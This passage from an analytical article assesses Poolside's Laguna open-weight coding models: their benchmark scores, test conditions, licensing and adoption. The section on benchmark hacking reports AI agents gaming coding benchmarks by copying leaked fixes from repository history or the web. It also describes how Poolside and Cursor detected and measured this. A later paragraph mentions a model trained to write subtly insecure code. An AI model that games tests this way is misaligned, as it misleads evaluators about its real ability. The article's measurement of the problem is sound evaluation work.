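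Both models are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Gemma 4 31B solved none of the tasks when Artificial Analysis later tested it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4.1.

Both models are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware could settle the comparison. The most useful test would run each model in both pool and a neutral harness, with the same tasks and limits. If XS.2 led in both harnesses, its advantage would clearly come from the model. If it led only in pool, it would make sense to choose the model and harness together.

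### How do the base models compare?

Poolside ran a better-matched test, but only on base models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* compares XS.2 with Gemma-4-26B-A4B and two other mixture-of-experts models of similar size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. The tests are single questions, so no agent harness affects the results. Poolside measured every XS.2 and Gemma score in its own evaluation framework.

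| Benchmark | XS.2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning and knowledge** | | | | |
| BBH | 80.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.1 |
| MMLU-STEM | 78.1 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.0 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| **Maths** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 75.4 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| MATH | 58.8 | 38.9 | 60.0 | 82.9 |
| **Coding** | | | | |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.3 | 18.1 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
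| MultiPL-E | 58.4 | 45.1 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 53.8 | 44.6 | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| CRUXEval, input | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| CRUXEval, output | 71.7 | 60.0 | 71.9 | 63.4 |

XS.2 beats Gemma on all ten benchmarks. Its lead ranges from 4.5 points on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, to 19.9 on MATH. XS.2 stores about a third more parameters than this Gemma model but uses slightly fewer per token, so neither has a clear advantage in size.

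Poolside made one adjustment in Gemma's favour, adding two spaces to the end of the standard MultiPL-E prompt. The original ending had made Gemma do very badly in C++, shell scripts and TypeScript, and the change mostly fixed this. Other benchmarks could have similar, less obvious formatting problems, but these would have to affect all ten benchmarks to explain the result.

Poolside used some of these benchmarks to choose XS.2's training data, which could have inflated its lead over Gemma. AutoMixer optimised the data mix for GSM8K, MultiPL-E, both parts of CRUXEval and MMLU, which includes MMLU-STEM. XS.2 leads Gemma by an average of 9.7 points on these five. Its average lead is larger, at 13.4 points, on MATH, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, which Poolside had held out. Tuning to particular tests therefore doesn't explain XS.2's advantage, although the held-out tests also covered maths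 and coding.

The results are good evidence that Poolside's pre-training produced a stronger base model for code than Google's did at this size. They are weaker evidence about the finished models, because post-training changes scores so much. Gemma-4-26B-A4B rises from 18.1% on LiveCodeBench as a base model to 77.1% in Google's test of the finished version, which reasons before it answers. Poolside's report has no LiveCodeBench score for the finished XS.2, and no base-model results for Gemma 4 31B, the model in its main comparison.

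XS.2's advantage over the other two models is narrower. It beats both on LiveCodeBench, MultiPL-E and BigCodeBench, but Qwen3.5 is ahead on the other seven tests, including all those for maths and general knowledge. Poolside also lists the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash as a reference point. XS.2 comes within 3 points of it on LiveCodeBench and MultiPL-E but is 16 points behind on BigCodeBench.

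### Which model is cheaper to run?

XS.2 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Gemma 4 31B, and Poolside included dense models in its comparison to highlight this efficiency. The table shows that this advantage does not carry over to memory to the same degree. The cache figure for XS.2 is calculated from its attention layers, and the Gemma figures come from Google's technical report.

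| | Laguna XS.2 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 3.0 | 30.7 | 3.8 |
| 16-bit weights (GB) | 66.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| 4-bit weights (GB) | 20.9 to 24.2 | 19.2 | 16.2 |
| 8-bit KV cache at 32,000 tokens (GB) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

A computer with enough memory for one of the two larger models will usually have enough for the other, but XS.2 should run much faster because the chip reads less data per token. At 4 bits per weight, it would have to read about 15 GB per token for Gemma and 1.5 GB for XS.2. Poolside's own 4-bit versions of XS.2 keep attention at 16 bits, which raises the amount to roughly 4 GB.

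The computation a task requires also depends on how many tokens the model generates. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B was unusually brief for a reasoning model, generating 39 million tokens across a full set of tests, compared with 98 million for Qwen3.5-27B. If XS.2 were as wordy as Qwen3.5-27B, it would generate 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemma but need only about a quarter of the arithmetic.

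XS.2 is therefore probably better and cheaper than Gemma 4 31B for code repair. For command-line work, it succeeds less often but costs less. It may still be the better choice when a program can check the result, because several attempts with XS.2 can cost less than one with Gemma.

### How does XS.2 compare with other small models?

At least one other model is a stronger competitor to XS.2 than Gemma 4 is. The table adds the other models from Poolside's comparison, plus Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Gemma from the Qwen team's announcement.

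| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2, May | 33 / 3 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 | 69.2 | 60.3 | 44.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 / 27 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 51.2 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 31 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
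| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25 / 4 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 13.8 | 34.2 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 / 24 | 68.0 | 55.7 | – | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not public | 73.3 | – | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not public | – | – | 52.4 | 46.3 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was available before XS.2, is almost the same size, has the same number of active parameters and beats it on all four benchmarks. It leads by 3 to 4 points on Verified and Pro, nearly 10 on Multilingual and 16 on Terminal-Bench. Each developer tested its own model in its own harness, so this comparison is more balanced than the one with Gemma. Qwen's result also shows that a model using only 3 billion parameters per token can score higher on Terminal-Bench than XS.2 does.

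In the May figures, XS.2 beats the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two benchmarks and loses to it on two. In April, it won only Multilingual. The two models are effectively tied on Verified in the May figures. XS.2 leads by 0.7 points with Poolside's listed Qwen score of 69.2%, but would trail by 0.1 points with the 70.0% reported in the Qwen3.6 announcement.

Poolside's choice of dense models for comparison also makes XS.2 look better. Poolside used Gemma's scores from a Qwen announcement but left out Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model in the same announcement that beats XS.2 on all four benchmarks by 5 to 12 points. XS.2 does outperform Gemma, a dense model with ten times as many active parameters, but partly because Gemma is weak at this kind of work for its size.

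XS.2 beats Devstral Small 2, a dense coding model from Mistral, on all three benchmarks where both have scores. It leads by only about 2 points on the two SWE-bench tests but by 13 on Terminal-Bench. XS.2 should also run faster because it has far fewer active parameters.

XS.2 has mixed results against the two closed models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 3.4 points higher than XS.2 on Verified, but about 7 lower on Pro and 6 lower on Terminal-Bench. XS.2 may lead on Pro and Terminal-Bench partly because Poolside tested it in its own harness, while Haiku's scores on both come from public leaderboards. Haiku's Verified score comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano beats XS.2 by 6 points on Pro and 11 on Terminal-Bench, the only two benchmarks for which Poolside lists Nano's scores.

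In the May update, Randery dropped Gemma from the comparison and kept Qwen3.6, the stronger rival. Poolside released XS 2.1 in July. Its biggest gain was 5.4 points on Multilingual, according to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna XS 2.1*. This extends its lead over Gemma 4 31B on that benchmark to 11 points, but XS 2.1 is still 5 points behind Gemma on Terminal-Bench and behind Qwen3.6 on all four benchmarks.

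## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Poolside's scores are probably an honest record of how the Laguna models perform in its own test setup. They are a poor guide to performance in other harnesses, and they can't show which of two models is better when the scores are only a few points apart. Several of Poolside's choices probably raised its scores, but it also closed loopholes that would have let the models look up answers, which should only have lowered the scores.

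### How did Poolside run the tests?

The table lists the main conditions of the May tests. The reasons come mostly from the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*.

| Condition | Likely effect on Laguna's scores | Poolside's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in pool, the training harness | Higher | Customers use the same harness |
| Up to 500 steps per task | Higher, if any | None given |
| Averages of several runs | Less random variation | Single runs can swing widely |
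| Repairs to faulty tasks | Higher | The faults had nothing to do with the model |
| Removal of leaked answers | Lower, if any | The official versions allow hacking |
| 32 processors, 48 GB and three hours per task on Terminal-Bench | Higher | Some tasks need more resources |
| Rivals' scores from their own developers | None, but rivals may look better | Poolside's setup could put rivals at a disadvantage |

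The harness probably matters most. At release, Poolside argued that people should see and use a model and its harness together, and the scores do describe what someone using pool, Poolside's own harness, would get. In July, Poolside argued instead that testing the successor S 2.1 in pool gave it no particular advantage, because many models reportedly do at least as well in mini-SWE-agent as in their developers' own harnesses. M.1 and XS.2 did much worse in mini-SWE-agent when Vals AI tested them, though Poolside's claim may be true of other companies' models.

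Poolside's step limit is also higher than the standard one. Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, normally allows 250 turns, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026). A higher limit helps only if a model would otherwise run out of steps, and Poolside hasn't said how often its models needed more than 250.

Poolside's documents give different numbers of runs for the same scores. The technical report gives four for every benchmark, while Randery gives three for SWE-Bench Pro, four for SWE-bench Verified, seven for Multilingual and five for Terminal-Bench. Randery's numbers match April's, so someone may have copied an old note. Poolside's model card for XS.2 also mixes old and new details, listing the May scores with April's temperature setting of 0.7 instead of 1.0.

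Averaging four runs instead of five makes little difference to the results. Terminal-Bench scores for the later XS 2.1 varied by about 2.8 points between runs, so an average of four runs would typically be off by 1.4 points and an average of five by 1.3. The wrong temperature is a bigger problem, because anyone who follows the card will run a different test.

Terminal-Bench also has only 89 tasks, and more runs can't make up for that. A different set of 89 equally hard tasks could easily move M.1's score by up to 5 points. This doesn't affect comparisons on the same tasks, but it limits how well the score measures performance on command-line work in general.

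### Did the repairs inflate the scores?

Poolside repaired 12 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 4 of 300 in Multilingual and 19 of 89 in Terminal-Bench, and it names each one. Most had faults that could make a correct solution fail. In Verified, for example, eight tasks relied on a public website that sometimes returns errors under heavy load, so Poolside ran its own copy. In SWE-Bench Pro, it corrected test names in three projects because the grader couldn't match them to the results.

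The repairs could have added at most 2.4 points to the Verified score and 1.3 points to the Multilingual score, and only if every repaired task had gone from certain failure to certain success. M.1's Terminal-Bench score could have risen more, by about 10 points if the model had always failed the 19 faulty tasks before the repairs and then solved them at its average rate of 46%. The true gain is probably much smaller, since many of the faults appeared only some of the time.

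Nearly all the repairs seem fair, because they restore what the task was meant to test. A few are judgement calls. In one Multilingual task, Poolside's containers handled a closed network connection differently from what the test required, so Poolside changed the test to accept the result. It has offered many of its changes to the benchmarks' maintainers. Until everyone uses them, Laguna's scores and some of its rivals' scores will come from slightly different tests.

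Poolside's time and hardware settings on Terminal-Bench raise a more serious question. Submissions to the official leaderboard can't change the time limit or the hardware, according to Codesota's page *Terminal-Bench*. GodelNumbering, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed to a task with an official limit of 20 minutes. Poolside allowed three hours, nine times as long. The commenter complained that many labs make such changes and so avoid part of what certain tasks are meant to test.

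The Qwen team tested Gemma 4 on machines as powerful as Poolside's, so hardware doesn't explain why Gemma beats XS.2 on this benchmark. But XS.2 may lead Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score comes from the official leaderboard, partly because XS.2 had more time and a faster machine.

### What is benchmark hacking?

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, so the fix may be in a later part of the project's history or somewhere on the web. The grader checks only whether the code works, so an agent that finds the fix can copy it and get full credit without working out what was wrong.

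NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, a term it uses for any case where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the real situation. A programmer fixing a new bug can also search the web, but won't find a finished fix for it.

The agent may be doing nothing that would be wrong outside a test. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* notes that employers want programmers who read a project's history and look for related code. Appen sells evaluation services and has worked with Poolside on detecting benchmark hacking. It also describes an example from Poolside's post *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, published on 11 May 2026, in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched for the commands from a video-game speedrun that matched its Terminal-Bench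 task.

In one of Poolside's own training experiments, the model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by about 20% over a weekend. The likely cause is that the containers still held project history from after each task's starting point, including the fixes, and the model learned to use it. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, because a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one.

Poolside's technical report says the official versions of all four benchmarks could be hacked through leaked history or web searches. For SWE-Bench Pro, Poolside deleted all history after the starting point. For Multilingual, it removed tags that pointed to later versions of each project. It used the repaired containers for every score in the report and sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

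Poolside also built a judge, a model that reads records of the agents' work and looks for these kinds of cheating. It applied the judge to every M.1 and XS.2 run behind the May scores, and people also reviewed the results. They found no significant hacking.

The result is reassuring, but Poolside doesn't say how many runs the judge flagged, how often it misses hacking, or how much hacking would count as significant. The result also doesn't cover the April runs. NIST had human reviewers confirm the cheating its own tool detected, and it still warns that the tool may have missed some.

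The main remaining concern is that the models may have searched the web for solutions. Several of Poolside's repairs deal with network errors, so at least some containers were probably online. The technical report doesn't describe any block on such searches, and without one the judge would be the main protection against them.

At one point in Laguna S 2.1's post-training, Poolside flagged more than half of the model's attempts at SWE-bench-type tasks because it had found the original fix online, according to Air Street Press. Telling the model not to use solutions from the web generally brought the share below 2%. The Terminal-Bench team gives a similar instruction in version 3.0 of its benchmark and calls it "surprisingly effective".

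The episode also suggests that Poolside's judge can detect this behaviour when it is common. For S 2.1, Poolside published the full record of every attempt in its final tests, so outsiders can look for hacking themselves. A similar release for M.1 and XS.2 would let outsiders check the May verdict.

### How much can hacking change a score?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured the effect in 2026 by running the same models in a standard setup and a sealed one, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The sealed setup hid the project's history and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages.

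| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Sealed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8 | 74.4 | −3.4 |
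| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.3 |

Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so the company wasn't just trying to make its competitors look bad. But it does have an interest in the conclusion, because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative.

Cursor also had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. Those attempts account for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but sealing the test lowered the score by only 14. The model could therefore probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, so the share of copied answers greatly overstates how much copying raised the score.

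The drops also reflect factors other than hacking. Blocking the internet stops an agent from reading documentation, and Jain notes that the results depend on the instructions. Cursor's containers also predated a fix to SWE-bench that removed later commit history.

Newer Claude models lost more than older ones such as Opus 4.6, which lost less than a point on both benchmarks. M.1 and XS.2 might hack less because they are weaker than any model in the table, but hacking also depends on how a model was trained. Composer lost more on SWE-Bench Pro than Opus 4.8 Max did, even though Opus 4.8 Max is the stronger model.

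The audit mainly casts doubt on comparisons between Laguna and models with similar scores. Poolside tested its models on repaired tasks, while the rivals' developers may have used leaky ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads M.1 by 3.4 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads XS.2 by 3.2. Leaks could explain gaps of that size, although nobody has shown that they do. Larger gaps are more reliable, since Claude Fable 5 would still be about 10 points ahead of M.1 even if its score dropped by as much as Composer's.

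### Why did the Multilingual scores fall?

Between April and May, both Laguna models improved on three benchmarks and got worse on one. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | +2.1 | −4.2 | +2.3 | +5.1 |
| Laguna XS.2 | +1.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | +5.6 |

Poolside hasn't explained the drop. Randery's May update doesn't mention it. A notice Poolside later added to Kant and Warner's announcement advertises "stronger scores" on the three benchmarks that improved but leaves out Multilingual.

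Both models' scores fell by more than four points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. XS 2.1's Multilingual score varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so chance alone should usually produce a difference of less than a point between two averages of four to seven runs.

The leak repair is the most likely cause of the lower Multilingual scores in May. Poolside's April notes mention only repairs for reliability, while the May report says that Poolside removed the tags pointing to later versions from every Multilingual task. Poolside published its post on benchmark hacking between the two sets of scores. If the models had sometimes found fixes through those tags in April, removing the tags would have lowered their scores.

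The size of the drop is also consistent with this explanation. The new settings raised both models' scores on the other two SWE-bench tests by about 2 points. If they would have done the same for Multilingual, something else must have lowered each model's score by about 6 points. In Cursor's audit, sealing the same benchmark lowered scores by between 0.3 and 9.1 points.

But Poolside changed other things at the same time. It raised the temperature, which could do more harm in programming languages a model handles less well. This could affect scores on Multilingual, which covers nine languages, more than scores on Verified, which covers only Python. Poolside also doubled the context window, which changes how the models encode positions in the text.

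SWE-Bench Pro is evidence against both explanations. It also covers several languages, and both models improved on it, so a higher temperature doesn't seem to hurt them outside Python. Poolside removed leaked history from SWE-Bench Pro too, and the scores didn't fall. Poolside may have already closed that leak before the April tests, but its April notes don't mention it.

The leak is probably the main cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. Someone could settle the question by running XS.2 on the original and repaired tasks with the same settings, since the weights and harness are available.

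How much XS.2's successor improved also depends on why XS.2's Multilingual score fell between April and May. *Laguna XS 2.1*, Poolside's model card, reports a 5.4-point gain over the May score, but the gain over the April score is only 0.7 points. If leaked answers had inflated the April score, the larger gain is the right one. If the new settings caused the drop, most of the 5.4-point gain only reversed it.

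### Are the benchmarks themselves sound?

Closing leaks in a container doesn't stop a model from recalling fixes it saw in training. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, partly for this reason. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), OpenAI had found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes from memory. OpenAI's audit also found flaws in 59.4% of the test cases it examined, but those probably weren't a random sample, since Epoch AI's estimate for the whole benchmark is much lower.

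Poolside published its Verified scores two months after OpenAI's announcement. It trained M.1 and XS.2 on trillions of tokens of code, which may include the projects behind the benchmark and their fixes. Poolside's judge checks for agents that retrieve answers, so it could easily miss one that memorized them during training. Most rival models may also have memorized answers, so memorization may affect the absolute scores more than the rankings.

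SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, also has serious problems. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would be roughly 220 of the 731 public tasks. Some of the broken tasks must still be passable, because Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0% in Cursor's sealed setup. If no correct solution could pass them, the highest possible score without cheating would be 70%.

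Broken tasks make a score harder to interpret because they can raise or lower it. If M.1 had failed every broken task, its 49.2% would mean it solved about 70% of the sound ones. If some broken tasks had tests that accept bad solutions, its true ability would be lower than that. Poolside corrected test names in three projects, but nobody has published how many of the tasks in OpenAI's estimate those corrections fixed.

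### What do independent tests show?

Vals AI appears to be the only outside organisation that has published benchmark results for both finished models. Hugging Face also lists XS.2 on its benchmark leaderboards, but the scores are identical to those on Poolside's model card, so they are almost certainly Poolside's own.

M.1 scored 17 points lower on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's test than in Poolside's. Some drop is normal, because developers tend to choose settings that suit their models. Devstral 2, GLM-4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped by an average of about 5 points. M.1 therefore dropped about 12 points more than that average, or about 4 more if Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty is right and its main score is wrong.

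The extra loss roughly measures how much M.1 depends on Poolside's conditions, above all the pool harness, though the limit on reply length may account for some of it. It isn't evidence that M.1 cheated in Poolside's tests, because an agent used to different tools would lose points in a stricter setup, just as one that had relied on looking up answers would.

Poolside's and Vals AI's results are probably closer on command-line work. Poolside hasn't published a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score for XS.2, but it lists XS 2.1 at 33.4%. XS 2.1 led XS.2 by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so XS.2 would probably have scored about 32% on 2.1 in Poolside's setup, roughly 6 points above Vals AI's result.

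The headline scores appear to be a poor guide to performance on long tasks, even in Poolside's own harness. DeepSWE, a harder benchmark from the company Datacurve, has longer tasks that are difficult to solve partially. According to Poolside's July results, XS 2.1 solves 70.9% of SWE-bench Verified but only 0.3% of DeepSWE. XS.2 is slightly weaker than XS 2.1 on all four of the original benchmarks, so it would probably do no better on DeepSWE. The test isn't out of reach for every Laguna model, since S 2.1 scored 40.4%.

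## How open are the Laguna models?

The Laguna models have open weights, but they don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Anyone may download M.1, XS.2 and their successors, modify them and sell products built on them. Poolside hasn't released the training data or training code, so nobody outside the company could train the same models again.

### What does a user get?

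Poolside offers each finished model on Hugging Face at 16 bits and in several quantized versions, and free programs such as vLLM can run them. The technical report describes the models' design and training methods. The pool harness is also free to install, but the licence on the weights covers only the models, so it doesn't give developers the right to modify or resell pool.

| | Laguna M.1 | Laguna XS.2 | Laguna S 2.1 |
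|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | public | public | public |
| Base model | public | none listed in June | on request |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Full records of benchmark runs | withheld | withheld | public |
| Training data | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Training code | withheld | withheld | withheld |

The base model matters to teams that want to do their own post-training, because the finished model already reflects Poolside's. On 22 June 2026, Poolside's Hugging Face profile listed a base version of M.1 but none of XS.2, although the company had planned one since April. Poolside asks anyone who wants the S 2.1 base model to send an e-mail. S 2.1's base model is therefore less open than M.1's, but Poolside discloses more about S 2.1's benchmark runs than about M.1's.

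Open weights also protect users when a company retires a model. In July, Poolside gave API users one week's notice that it would remove XS.2 from the service because XS 2.1 had replaced it. Anyone who had downloaded XS.2 could keep running it.

### What do the licences allow?

Apache 2.0 permits private, commercial and governmental use without payment. People who pass the model on must keep the licence text and notices and mark the files they changed. Users don't have to publish their changes, so a bank could fine-tune XS.2 on its own code and keep the result secret. The licence also grants rights to any Poolside patents that the model necessarily uses, but users lose those rights if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent.

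Poolside can only license rights it holds. If a book publisher or the developer of a teacher model had a valid claim over part of the training data, the Apache licence wouldn't settle it. Because Poolside hasn't named most of its sources, users can't judge this risk for themselves.

The Apache Software Foundation wrote the Apache 2.0 licence for software in 2004, and its terms refer to source code and compiled code, so they fit model weights awkwardly. Poolside switched to OpenMDW-1.1 for XS 2.1 and S 2.1. It describes this licence, which Nvidia and the Linux Foundation support, as fully permissive and designed for models and the material that comes with them. The switch mainly saves lawyers from working out how software terms apply to weights, and it probably makes little difference to someone who only runs or fine-tunes a model.

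### Why open weights aren't open source

OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires a developer to release the parameters and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It may withhold data that it can't legally share, but it must say where the training data came from, explain how it processed the data, and list the datasets that others can download or buy.

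The Laguna models meet the first requirement and half of the second, since outsiders have the parameters and the code for running the models, but not the training code. The technical report describes the data filtering and the final mix in some detail, but names only one pre-training source, Common Crawl. A skilled team could use those methods to build a similar model, but it would have to find its own code, books and papers to train on.

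This is normal for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that OSI asks for. But fuller disclosure is possible. The same report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

Poolside also has a commercial reason to withhold its training software. Nvidia would have had much less reason to pay for a Model Factory licence if Poolside had published the code in April. The weights, by contrast, lose value quickly as newer models appear. It makes sense for Poolside to give away the model and keep the means of making it, but this limits what outside researchers can learn. For example, they can study how XS.2 behaves but can't search its training data for answers to benchmark tasks.

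### How access to M.1 changed

In late April, people could use M.1 online but had to ask Poolside for the weights. Poolside made the weights public on 18 June 2026, in both base and finished versions. It announced the change on its Hugging Face profile without giving a reason. One likely factor is that Poolside had been training S 2.1 since 22 May, so it had less to lose by giving M.1 away.

S 2.1 followed on 21 July. It has 118 billion total parameters and 8 billion active ones, so it needs about half as much memory as M.1 and about a third as much arithmetic per token. It can handle up to 1 million tokens at once, compared with M.1's 262,144. According to Poolside, S 2.1 used the same pre-training data as XS 2.1, and most of its advantage over the XS models comes from post-training. Poolside gave it more time and more steps per task during reinforcement learning, and ran the same tasks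 in several harnesses so that the model would depend less on pool.

Much of the improvement depends on long reasoning. With reasoning turned off, S 2.1 solves 16.5% of DeepSWE, the benchmark of long coding tasks, and writes about 99,000 tokens per attempt. With reasoning on, it solves 40.4% and writes about 249,000. Users who turn reasoning off to save time therefore get performance well below the headline score.

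S 2.1 has replaced M.1 in practice. On 25 November 2026, Poolside's models page featured only S 2.1 and XS 2.1 and called S 2.1 its strongest model for agentic coding. M.1's weights are still useful to researchers who want a large base model, but S 2.1 is usually the better choice for coding because it is cheaper to run and scores higher.

Poolside doesn't appear to have released another Laguna model since July. At S 2.1's launch, it said a larger model had begun pre-training the week before, but that model was still missing from the page four months later. The Nvidia deal may explain why. Dina reports that in an August letter to investors, Poolside explained why it had stopped building frontier models, those that compete with the world's best. According to the letter, Poolside could have built one with 10,000 to 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but next year's frontier models would need a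 cluster more than ten times larger. The founders said they weren't ready to share their new plans, so it isn't clear whether the larger Laguna will be released.

### Does the West need more open-weight models?

Poolside says that "the West needs strong open-weight models" and presents Laguna as a contribution to meeting that need. According to The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1*, Poolside wanted to give Western companies and governments a model they could run themselves without sending data to a foreign provider.

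That argument doesn't favour a Western model over a Chinese one, because a bank that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers doesn't send data to China either. There are better reasons to want a Western model. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code in certain situations, and buyers would find this hard to detect from the weights alone. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best models, and some government customers can't use Chinese models whatever their quality. But a buyer who worries about hidden behaviour should also want to inspect the training data, which Poolside doesn't provide.

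Poolside's evidence for a Western shortage includes at least one weak claim. According to The Next Web, the company said that no Western developer had published the weights of a model about the size of S 2.1 in the 11 months before its release. Yet Poolside's own launch comparison includes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 4 (119 billion). Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, just seven months before S 2.1 came out. Poolside may have meant something narrower, such as models that code well. S 2.1 scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 38.6% for Nemotron 3 Super and 21.4% for Mistral Small 4.

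In a press release that AI Magazine carried, Poolside called S 2.1 "the West's most capable open-weight model". The table shows the scores Poolside published that month for S 2.1 and some other open models, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Country | Total parameters (billions) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | US | 118 | 70.2 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
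| Inkling | US | 975 | 63.8 | 54.3 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 550 | 56.4 | – | – |
| Hy3 | China | 295 | 71.7 | 57.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | China | 1,600 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 753 | – | – | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2,800 | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |

For agentic coding, the claim was reasonable in July. S 2.1 beat both of the larger American models on the tests they shared, although Poolside ran it in pool and took the other scores from elsewhere. These tests all involve writing software or using a command line, so they don't support a claim about general capability. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, led S 2.1 by 18 points on Terminal-Bench and 29 on DeepSWE. But it has about 24 times as many total parameters, so the two models suit different buyers.

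By December, the leading Chinese and American open models had both changed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days, by taking an open model's score on a general capability index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

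Chinese developers were therefore about three months ahead of American ones in open models. This supports Poolside's view that the West was behind, but it doesn't mean that the West had no strong open models. Amazon had released Ergo's weights only two days before Raschka's comparison. The American company Reflection had introduced its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. In *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, Constantin (2026) presents Beam as a rival to the Chinese model.

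A gap in days also depends on when companies release models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Longer-term averages are steadier. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months.

Poolside may now help close the gap mostly through the engineers who are to work on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Dina reports that Poolside predicts in the investor letter that open models will make human-level capability a commodity. If that happens, the West may well get its open models, but Poolside doesn't expect to earn much from building them.

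### How many people use the models?

Hugging Face reported about 232,000 downloads for the 16-bit version of XS.2 in the month to 22 June, and about 11,500 for Poolside's three quantized versions combined. M.1 had about 2,700, but its weights had been public for only four days. Two months later, Poolside's model card showed 6,555 downloads of M.1 in the previous month.

These download numbers aren't counts of users, because an automated system that fetches the same model every day adds to the total each time. They also leave out people who get XS.2 through Ollama, which may be why the quantized versions, which most personal computers need, make up only 5% of the XS.2 downloads. Still, the difference in downloads between the two models is large enough to be meaningful. M.1 needs a server with several expensive chips, and no outside company was offering it through Hugging Face's hosting service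 in August.

Outside developers have done some work with M.1. By August, Hugging Face listed 13 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones. That is modest for a flagship model, and by then S 2.1 had left developers little reason to build on M.1.

### What has Poolside disclosed about safety?

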